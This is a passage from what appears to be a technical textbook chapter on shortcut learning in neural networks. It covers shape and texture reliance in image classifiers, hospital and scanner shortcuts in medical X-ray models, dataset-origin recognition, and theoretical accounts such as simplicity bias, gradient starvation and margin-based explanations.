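Burgert and colleagues proposed measuring reliance instead, by removing most of one cue from an ordinary photograph and seeing how much accuracy drops. They took 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They suppressed global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as the contour of a head. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

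The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

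The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. A classifier that only counted small patches of texture should have done much better on the shuffled images, because shuffling leaves most of those patches intact.

The modern recipe raised the 28% to 62% without changing the architecture. It uses 600 passes through the data instead of 100, a different optimizer and loss, and augmentations that blend training images, paste pieces of one into another, or erase parts of them. Because these changes were made together, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some augmentations resemble the shuffling in the test, so the improvement may not extend to other changes of shape.

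They also applied the method to networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture that were trained on other kinds of images. Those trained on satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on color. Like the restyling experiment, this suggests that the training data largely determine which cues a network uses.

### Preference and reliance

A simple classifier could produce both studies' results, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose it adds up points for the correct class, three from shape and four from texture, and gets a photograph right if the total is at least five. When shape and texture indicate different classes, it always chooses the texture's class, because four points beat three. Now suppose a filter leaves 52% of the texture and a shuffle leaves 18% of the shape. The total is 3 + 2.1 = 5.1 after filtering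 but only 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 after shuffling, so the classifier gets only the filtered photograph right. By the suppression test, it would count as relying on shape, although it gives texture more weight.

The 52% and 18% are Burgert and colleagues' measurements of how much texture their filter left and how much shape survived the 6-by-6 shuffle. The two measures aren't on a common scale, but they suggest the shape test was harsher. If both transformations had removed 60% of their cue, the classifier would have had 5.2 points without shape and 4.6 without texture, and the conclusion would have been reversed.

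Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew only these edges onto unshuffled photographs. With a 4-by-4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 81% with the edges alone and 55% with shuffling. With an 8-by-8 grid, it scored 54% and 7%. The edges therefore explain much of the drop in score, but not all of it.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the two kinds of suppression equally strong. They blurred images to remove texture and bent them smoothly to disrupt shape, which avoids the artificial edges. To measure the damage, they described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated J, the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. Their index of damage is

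1 − J(altered images)/J(original images),

so a value of 0.4 means that the categories have become 40% less separable. At equal values of the index, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

Matching the damage may not be the main reason for the reversal. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each transformation, ResNet-50 kept less accuracy under blurring (64%) than under bending (72%), and three of the other four CNNs showed the same order, so changing the transformations was enough to change the result. The index J is also open to question, because Jiang and colleagues calculated it on the same 800 images they had used to choose the directions that best separate the categories. With up to 512 features per image, some of the separation in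 the original images may be accidental, and losing it would count as damage.

Blurring is also probably not mainly a test of texture, because it softens contours as well. In the main robustness test by Geirhos and colleagues, blur was the only kind of distortion that hurt the network trained on restyled images, which had the 81% shape preference, more than the ordinary network. If blur mostly removed texture, the network trained on restyled images should have tolerated it better. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the transformations and networks they tested, and they don't regard preference and reliance results as inherently contradictory.

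The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture so that it can contain small shapes, such as the individual bottles in a wall of bottles. Burgert and colleagues count a contour of that size as local shape, and suggest that reliance on local shape may explain the cue-conflict results. Under either definition, an ordinary ResNet-50 relies more than people do on detail smaller than the whole object.

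### The texture claim after the 2026 studies

The claim that standard ImageNet-trained CNNs usually follow texture in the cue-conflict images has held up, although the images favor texture in some ways. The stronger claim that they recognize objects by texture alone is false, because their accuracy drops on shuffled photographs and their inner layers contain shape information. It is unsettled whether they rely more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs, because the answer has changed with the method used to suppress these cues.

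Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, still call the preference for texture inherent to the convolutional architecture, which is hard to reconcile with a ResNet-50 that reached a shape preference of 81%. Their experiments also show that a preference for shape isn't always desirable. They compared a standard network with one whose filters cover a wider area, which encourages the use of shape, and retrained only the last layer of each. The shape-oriented network did 3.1 points better on sketches but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds. Many breeds have similar outlines and different coats, so a classifier that ignores texture loses useful information. For such classes, minimizing the average error favors texture, as it favored the background in the noisy-shape case.

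The failure on restyled photographs doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. The objections concern the 1,280 cue-conflict images and the comparison with people, whereas Stylized-ImageNet has correct labels and needs no human baseline. Hermann and colleagues got almost the same result with a separately trained ResNet-50, 17.0% compared with 16.4%. Brushstrokes disturb both texture and small contours, so a network relying on either would be expected to fail. The modern training recipe may reduce the failure, but Burgert and colleagues tested that recipe on shuffled and filtered photographs, so its 62% doesn't measure performance on restyled ones.

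## Failures when the data come from another source

A researcher who swaps a background or a texture knows what has changed, but moving a network to another hospital changes the patients, the X-ray machines, the image-processing software and the way doctors record diagnoses all at once. The network may also have learned to recognize the hospitals it trained on. If pneumonia is common at one of them and rare at another, the network can use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting the diagnosis.

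### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems:

| Hospital system | Images | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
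| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

They started from DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it using SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. In the NIH and Mount Sinai data, they kept all of each patient's images in the same split. They used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia networks.

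They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score from the network than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a network that never predicts pneumonia would be right 98.8% of the time at NIH.

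| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on a single hospital system did significantly worse at the other training hospital. These drops don't exactly measure the effect of changing hospitals, because one hospital's images may be harder to classify than another's. Comparing two networks on the same images avoids this problem. On the NIH images, the Mount Sinai network's AUC was only 0.033 below the NIH network's, although it was 0.085 lower than on its own hospital's images. On the Mount Sinai images, the NIH network's AUC was 0.107 below the Mount Sinai network's, about twice the NIH network's own drop of 0.055. This larger gap may partly reflect the amount of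 training data, since the Mount Sinai network had trained on about ten times as many pneumonia cases.

The network trained on both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test set so that the network detected at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it falsely flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia at the training hospitals and 77% in Indiana.

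### How recognizing the hospital raised the score

The same network scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. Its 0.931 on the combined set comes mostly from pairs of patients at different hospitals.

A rule that uses only the hospital an image came from can score every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital, about 73% of the pairs in the combined test set consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, and the rule gets all of these right. In about 2% of pairs, the sick patient is from NIH and the healthy one from Mount Sinai, and the rule gets these wrong. In the remaining 25%, both patients are from the same hospital, so the rule gives them the same score and earns half credit. This adds up to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, and it got 0.861.

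The network's results within each hospital account for only about 0.20 of its AUC of 0.931, so it must have ranked about 98% of the mixed pairs correctly. If it judged by the lungs alone, its performance within either hospital would suggest a much lower percentage.

The network found pneumonia about as well in Indiana as within either training hospital, and it scored higher there than the two single-hospital networks. The failure therefore lies in the test score of 0.931, which overstated how well the network could tell sick patients from healthy ones within any one hospital. The drop to 0.815 doesn't mean that the network became worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana.

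Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. It often used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but covering the markers would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

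Using the hospital to predict pneumonia also lowers the empirical risk. The odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH, so the best classifier for the combined data multiplies its odds by this factor for a Mount Sinai image. The hospital plays the same role here as the background in the noisy-shape case. At a third hospital, multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor would not change how the patients are ranked. The ranking gets worse if some patients' images look more like Mount Sinai's than others do for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, such as the type of machine.

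Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

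### Changing only the prevalence gap

Zech and colleagues tested whether the prevalence gap causes the misleading scores by assembling five training groups that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each group had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of those 20,000 had pneumonia.

| Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
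|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal prevalence, the network did equally well at its training hospitals and in Indiana. As the gap in prevalence widened, scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Because nothing else differed between the groups, the gap must have caused the rise at the training hospitals. It probably also made the networks worse at recognizing pneumonia itself, but the evidence for this is weaker because the confidence intervals of the Indiana scores overlap.

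The study's main weakness is that Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Only three of the five main comparisons showed a significant loss. The other two tested the single-hospital networks in Indiana and could have missed a moderate loss.

The hospitals also differed in what counted as pneumonia. The labeling software for Mount Sinai marked an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while people labeled the Indiana images by hand. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may come from different labels or sicker patients, but these can't explain the differences among the five groups.

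### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so researchers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. The source then predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and a network can correctly classify every training image, and every test image from the same sources, without using any information from the lungs. Signs of disease in the lungs are less reliable, so minimizing the average error favors features that identify the source.

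In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this practice of taking negative and positive images from different sources. They used the 112,120 NIH images as negatives and 408 images from a public collection of journal figures and web images as positives. Like earlier COVID-19 studies, they trained DenseNet-121 with mini-batch SGD to minimize the empirical risk. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Valencia, Spain.

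DeGrave and colleagues tested two of several other possible explanations. The first was that the networks were too flexible. Smaller models should then transfer better, but AlexNet and a logistic regression on fixed image features had just as large a gap. The second was that journals may prefer to print X-rays with visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

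The researchers then edited images to see what the networks used. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. The odds for the negative image therefore became about a million times higher, although its lungs had not changed. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These results come from individual images, so they show that the networks could use such details but not how often they did.

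In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) first tried to remove obvious clues that were unrelated to the disease. In several earlier studies, the patients without COVID-19 were children aged one to five, so a network could tell the groups apart by the size of the rib cage. The team compared COVID-19 with other pneumonia, avoided images taken from publications, and cropped each X-ray to the lungs. They used Adam to train a small classifier on top of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and left most of the ResNet-50 unchanged.

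| COVID-19 training images | Pneumonia training images | AUC, same sources | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia, Spain | Valencia, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 means that, at the new sources, an image of ordinary pneumonia usually got a higher COVID-19 score than an image of COVID-19. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, so the network must have used a feature that was misleading at the new sources. For example, the new pneumonia images might have resembled the German images more than the new COVID-19 images did.

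Training on two collections from the same regional health system seems to have helped, but the test sources also changed, so the improvement from 0.38 to 0.63 may not come from the training data alone. DeGrave and colleagues paired the same two Spanish collections and still found high performance on new images from them but low performance on images from other sources. One collection came from a single hospital before the pandemic and the other from several hospitals during it, so they differ in many ways that a network could use.

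Ben Ahmed and colleagues also continued training the German–NIH network on 80 COVID-19 images and 80 pneumonia images from two new sources. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but the positives and negatives again came from different sources, so the network may just have learned to tell the new sources apart.

A network can perform well at a new hospital without relying on signs of the disease, because some shortcuts work at many hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals not used in training. If technicians everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed and from the front, the direction of the beam predicts disease at every hospital. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating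 hospital supply both positive and negative images, which would at least keep an image's hospital of origin from revealing the diagnosis.

### Changing the hospital and changing the machine

Most studies that test a network at a new hospital also change the X-ray machine, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, separated them by using two Spanish hospitals that owned the same model of Fujifilm machine. They trained a VGG-16 network to recognize COVID-19 from 300 X-rays taken with that machine at the first hospital. Half of the images in every training and test set showed COVID-19, so the network couldn't infer the diagnosis from prevalence.

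| Machine at the second hospital | Loss in AUC |
|---|---|
| Same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Carestream | 0.189 |
| General Electric | 0.335 |

Performance fell by about 0.10 when only the hospital changed, and by nearly twice as much on images from the Carestream machine. On images from the General Electric machine, the network did no better than guessing. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues attribute this to the detector's response function, which sets how X-ray intensity becomes pixel brightness. The function is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear in the General Electric one. This is plausible, but the General Electric machine also processes its images differently, and one machine of this type isn't enough to separate the two causes. Each test set had only 94 images.

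When the researchers grouped the test images by the network's own features, the groups matched the three manufacturers rather than the diagnosis. They suggest training a separate network for each model of machine, and support this by comparing two networks trained on images from both hospitals. Replacing about a third of the Fujifilm training images with General Electric ones lowered the AUC on the first hospital's Fujifilm images by 0.052. But they didn't test the mixed network on General Electric images, where the mixed training data would be most likely to help.

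Other X-ray studies report performance drops of similar size at new hospitals, though rarely to chance level. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* reports an AUC of 0.925 on images from the original source and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. In *Deep Neural Network Augments Performance of Junior Residents in Diagnosing COVID-19 Pneumonia*, the AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.859, and the performance of five competing methods also fell.

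A high score at the original hospital doesn't even show which of two models will transfer better. *Elbow trauma in children* compares two models for detecting abnormalities in elbow X-rays. Their AUCs were almost equal at the original source, 0.983 and 0.975, but fell to 0.916 and 0.793 on 120 patients from elsewhere. The second model's false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 53%. These models, like the Spanish ones, date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe medical systems trained since then.

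### Tissue slides from five hospitals

Pathologists look for cancer in thin, stained slices of tissue, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan the slices. The *WILDS* (2020) collection of tests for distribution shift therefore includes Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. The task is to decide whether a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a slide contains tumor tissue.

In the split described in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. One test set has 33,560 other patches from the same slides, and another has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a different hospital. Half of the patches in each set contain tumor tissue, so a difference in prevalence between the training and test hospitals can't cause a drop in accuracy, although it could in the pneumonia study.

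The comparison between the two test sets still mixes the effect of a new hospital with the effect of new slides and patients. Patches from a slide that the network has already seen share its staining and come from the same patient, so they are easier than patches from a new slide at the same hospital. Part of any drop in performance at the new hospital would therefore probably also occur with new patients at the original hospitals. The 85,054 patches are also far from independent. They come from only ten slides, so one unusual slide could noticeably change the result.

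### Recognizing where photographs come from

Ordinary photo collections also carry marks of their source. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 image data sets a picture came from, a test they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier did much better than chance, although researchers had meant many of these data sets to represent the visual world in general. Torralba and Efros also found that models trained on one data set did poorly on others.

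Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger collections. They trained a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, on a million images each from YFCC (photos from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (images from the web archive Common Crawl). The network identified the source collection of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was 77.8% for AlexNet, from 2012, and 72.4% for a ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters.

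Memorization can't explain these scores, because Liu and He tested the networks on new images, and the scores improved with larger training sets. As a control, they randomly divided a single collection into several artificial ones. The networks could then learn only by memorizing individual images, which became harder as the number of images grew.

Liu and He tested how well a network could tell three collections apart, using all 20 combinations of three from a set of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. It ranged from 62.8% to 72.1% in the other four, which were exactly the combinations that contained both DataComp and LAION, two collections drawn from Common Crawl. A network that always recognized the third collection but guessed between these two would be right 67% of the time, so collections from the same source seem to be almost indistinguishable.

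Researchers disagree about what the network recognizes. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that it mostly recognizes the original size of the image. They report that 20 human experts averaged only 45.4% on the three collections, far below the network with 7,000 parameters. The collections contain images of different typical sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces in the pixels. Networks could still tell the collections apart when the photographs were replaced with computer-generated patterns without objects, so such traces can be enough.

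Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted the real photographs into groups by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The groups matched the collections barely better than chance. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than Liu and He's accuracy suggests. But a sorting algorithm finds the most prominent groups, such as animals and buildings, and these can occur in every collection in different proportions, so a near-chance match doesn't rule out differences in content that a trained classifier could use.

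If the source predicts the label, a faint trace of resizing can be as useful a shortcut as a difference in subject.

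## Why gradient descent prefers shortcuts

In the perfect-shape case, the background predicts 95% of the training labels but the shape predicts all of them, so the exact risk minimizer uses only the shape. Some real tasks are of this kind. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair color determines whether the label is "blond". Trained networks still do badly on the rare examples where the background or the person's gender points to the wrong label. The usual explanation has four premises:

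1. The shortcut predicts the label on most training examples.
2. The shortcut is simpler than the core feature, so gradient descent learns it first.
3. Once the network fits an example, that example's gradient shrinks.
4. The core feature therefore gets too little gradient, and the network learns it late or never.

Backgrounds and traces of the hospital do predict labels in training, so the first premise is safe. The third follows from the logistic loss. Let m = y·f(x) be the margin, where f(x) is the network's score, so that a positive m means a correct answer. The slope of log(1 + e^(−m)) has size 1/(1 + e^m), and this number is the weight of the example in the next update:

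| Margin m | −5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient weight | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

An example with a margin of 5 has about a seventy-fifth of the influence it had at the start.

Shrinking gradients can't preserve a shortcut by themselves. Suppose a network uses only the background and has a margin of 5 on the 95% of images where the background agrees with the label and −5 on the rest. The images that agree contribute 0.95 × 0.007 = 0.006 to the update. The exceptions contribute 0.05 × 0.993 = 0.050, about eight times as much, so they push the network away from the background. The shortcut can survive if there are no exceptions, if training stops too early, or if the network memorizes the exceptions from other details.

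### Whether networks learn simple features first

Testing the second premise requires a definition of "simple". *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, a single threshold. A 5-slab feature, in which the two classes occupy five alternating bands, needs four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of SGD to find models that use the simplest features.

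One of Shah and colleagues' data sets has 50 features, one linear and 49 more complex ones with five bands, and each determines the label by itself. To measure which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on performance, while shuffling the linear one reduced it to chance. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A wide network still ignored the complex features when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn these features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the linear one.

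The networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less accurate. In another data set, the linear feature was right 95% of the time and the seven-band features were always right. The networks reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy in training but only 94% to 95% on the test set, and their test accuracy fell to 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. They had evidently memorized most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong. Networks trained on the seven-band features alone made no test errors, so the simplicity bias hurt accuracy even without a distribution shift.

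Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. The photographs were learnable too, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on them alone. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-band feature. After a constant number of gradient steps, the test error is already close to zero, but the weights on the three-band feature have hardly moved from their random initial values.

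All this evidence comes from data that the researchers assembled from separate parts. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on such data because nobody had a general definition of a feature, and they supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody can count the pieces needed to recognize a bird in an ordinary photograph, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real spurious features are usually the simple ones. Simplicity bias can also cause problems without a shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network can perform worse on one group than another, even in balanced data, merely because that group's examples are harder for it to learn.

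Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a preference for simple features early in training also doesn't explain why later training doesn't correct the network's reliance on them. Explaining that requires showing how learning the early feature affects learning the later one.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way a frequent feature makes a network slower to learn a rarer one. If all examples of a class contain the frequent feature and only some contain the rarer one, the network fits them with the frequent feature, and little gradient remains for learning the rarer one.

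The effect already appears in a linear model. Suppose every example has a shortcut of strength 4 and a core feature of strength 1, both indicating the correct label. Starting from zero, the shortcut's weight grows four times as fast, so its contribution to the margin is always 16 times as large. If we measure training time as the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate, the results are:

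| Features present | Training time | Total margin | Core feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 152 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Both | 9 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 152 | 7.9 | 0.5 |

If the shortcut reverses after 152 units of training time, the model gets every example wrong, because the shortcut then contributes −7.4 to the margin and the core feature contributes only 0.5. If training continued with the shortcut present, the core feature would not contribute 5 until the total margin reached 85, which would take about 5 × 10³⁵ units.

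Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result in *Gradient Starvation* for very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their parameters. With two coupled features and weight decay, increasing the strength of the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof relies on approximations. It describes the solution that training converges to, so longer training would not undo the effect.

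They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two curved clusters of points that it could separate only by using both horizontal and vertical position. It learned a curved boundary. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network stopped using the vertical position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, Adam and other architectures did not change this.

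If large margins on the shortcut keep the network from learning the core feature, limiting those margins should help. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. In CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, accuracy on this group rose from 40.4% with ordinary training to 83.2% with a variant of the penalty, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant had four settings to tune, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

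In their other well-known test, on digits whose color predicts the label, a quarter of the labels are wrong. The digit's shape can therefore be right only 75% of the time, while color is right 80% or 90% of the time in training. This makes the shortcut the best training predictor, as in the noisy-shape case, so the experiment doesn't test the four premises. But it does show how the penalty works. On images with color and no digit, the penalized network scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary one, so it had learned the color too. When digit and color conflicted, it scored 67.2%, against 23.9% for the ordinary network. It had learned both features and was less confident about color. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned all methods on the test condition, which makes these scores optimistic.

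### Geometric skew and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the simplest conditions under which models still fail. In the tasks they studied, the core feature determines the label, a linear model can use it, and its distribution never changes. The background takes only two values and is independent of the core feature within each class. These conditions rule out noise and differences in complexity as explanations for a shortcut.

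In the simplest such task, we can multiply each input by its label, so that positive numbers indicate the correct class, and write it as (core, background). The majority examples are then at (1, 1) and the exceptions at (1, −1). Gradient descent on a linear model with separable data approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which here puts no weight on the background, the shortcut feature, however rare the exceptions are. Yet linear models do use the background in larger tasks that meet the same conditions, and Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons for this.

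**Geometric skew** arises because a large group usually contains harder examples than a small one. Suppose the hardest majority example is at (0.5, 1) and the hardest exception is at (2, −1). A classifier that uses only the core feature has a smallest margin of 0.5. A classifier with weights (0.8, 0.6), which also have length 1, has

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1 and 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

This doubles the smallest margin, and no other direction makes it larger. But if the hardest majority example appears on the opposite background, its score becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier mislabels it. Training longer does not correct the error, because gradient descent converges to this solution.

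In general, the size of the effect depends on a ratio r. Its numerator is the length of the weight vector needed to classify the exceptions with a margin of 1 using only the core feature, and its denominator is the length needed to classify all the examples that way. If the background has strength 1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. For r = 0.01 the weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the background of any example whose margin was 1 causes the classifier to get it wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues found on MNIST and CIFAR10 that the required length grows with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases, but they don't prove it.

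**Statistical skew** affects models even when the geometry is harmless. Return to the points (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let a share q = 0.1 of the examples be exceptions. In the first steps all examples have the same gradient weight, so the core weight grows in proportion to 1 and the background weight in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later gradients correct this, but they are tiny by then. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss, and very small steps, we can solve the equations exactly. After training time t, the core weight plus the background weight is ln(1 + 2(1 − q)t), and the core weight minus the background weight is ln(1 + 2qt). This gives:

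| Training time | Core weight | Background weight | Background ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

The background weight never shrinks, but it becomes small relative to the core weight. This happens slowly, with a thousand times more training roughly halving the ratio of the two. If an example has a core feature of strength 0.1 and an opposing background, the model still misclassifies it after 1,000 units of training but would classify it correctly after a million.

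Neural networks usually have both skews at once. To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. But networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the spurious feature, in a digit task and in a CIFAR10 task with a colored line.

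Nagarajan and colleagues show that linear models on these easy tasks don't rely on the shortcut when both skews are absent. They conclude that no single mechanism explains all shortcuts. Geometric skew doesn't fit the four premises, because it can lead a model to rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut isn't simpler and the model has enough time to train.

### The preference for large margins

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning mainly to this preference for large margins. They built a linear task with 1,000 training examples and 300 input coordinates. One coordinate, the core feature, is ±1 and always matches the label. Another, the shortcut, is ±10 and matches the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are noise. Logistic regression reached 100% training accuracy, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. On data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed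 below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The shortcut's larger scale favors it in a classifier that needs small weights, because a margin of 1 takes a weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut but 1 on the core feature. Relying on the shortcut misclassifies the training exceptions, but the classifier can correct these errors with the noise coordinates, which identify individual examples, much as in benign overfitting. An example's noise has an overlap of about 298 with itself and typically about 17 with another example's noise, so memorizing the exceptions changes their own scores much more than those of other examples, including new exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that if the exceptions are rare enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut's scale is large enough, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature, and accuracy on new exceptions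 is then no better than chance.

The example requires memorization. The network fits the exceptions using noise, which is why their strong gradients fail to remove the shortcut. The model isn't overparameterized, since there are more training examples than parameters, and neither feature is more complex than the other in Shah and colleagues' sense, because both are linear.

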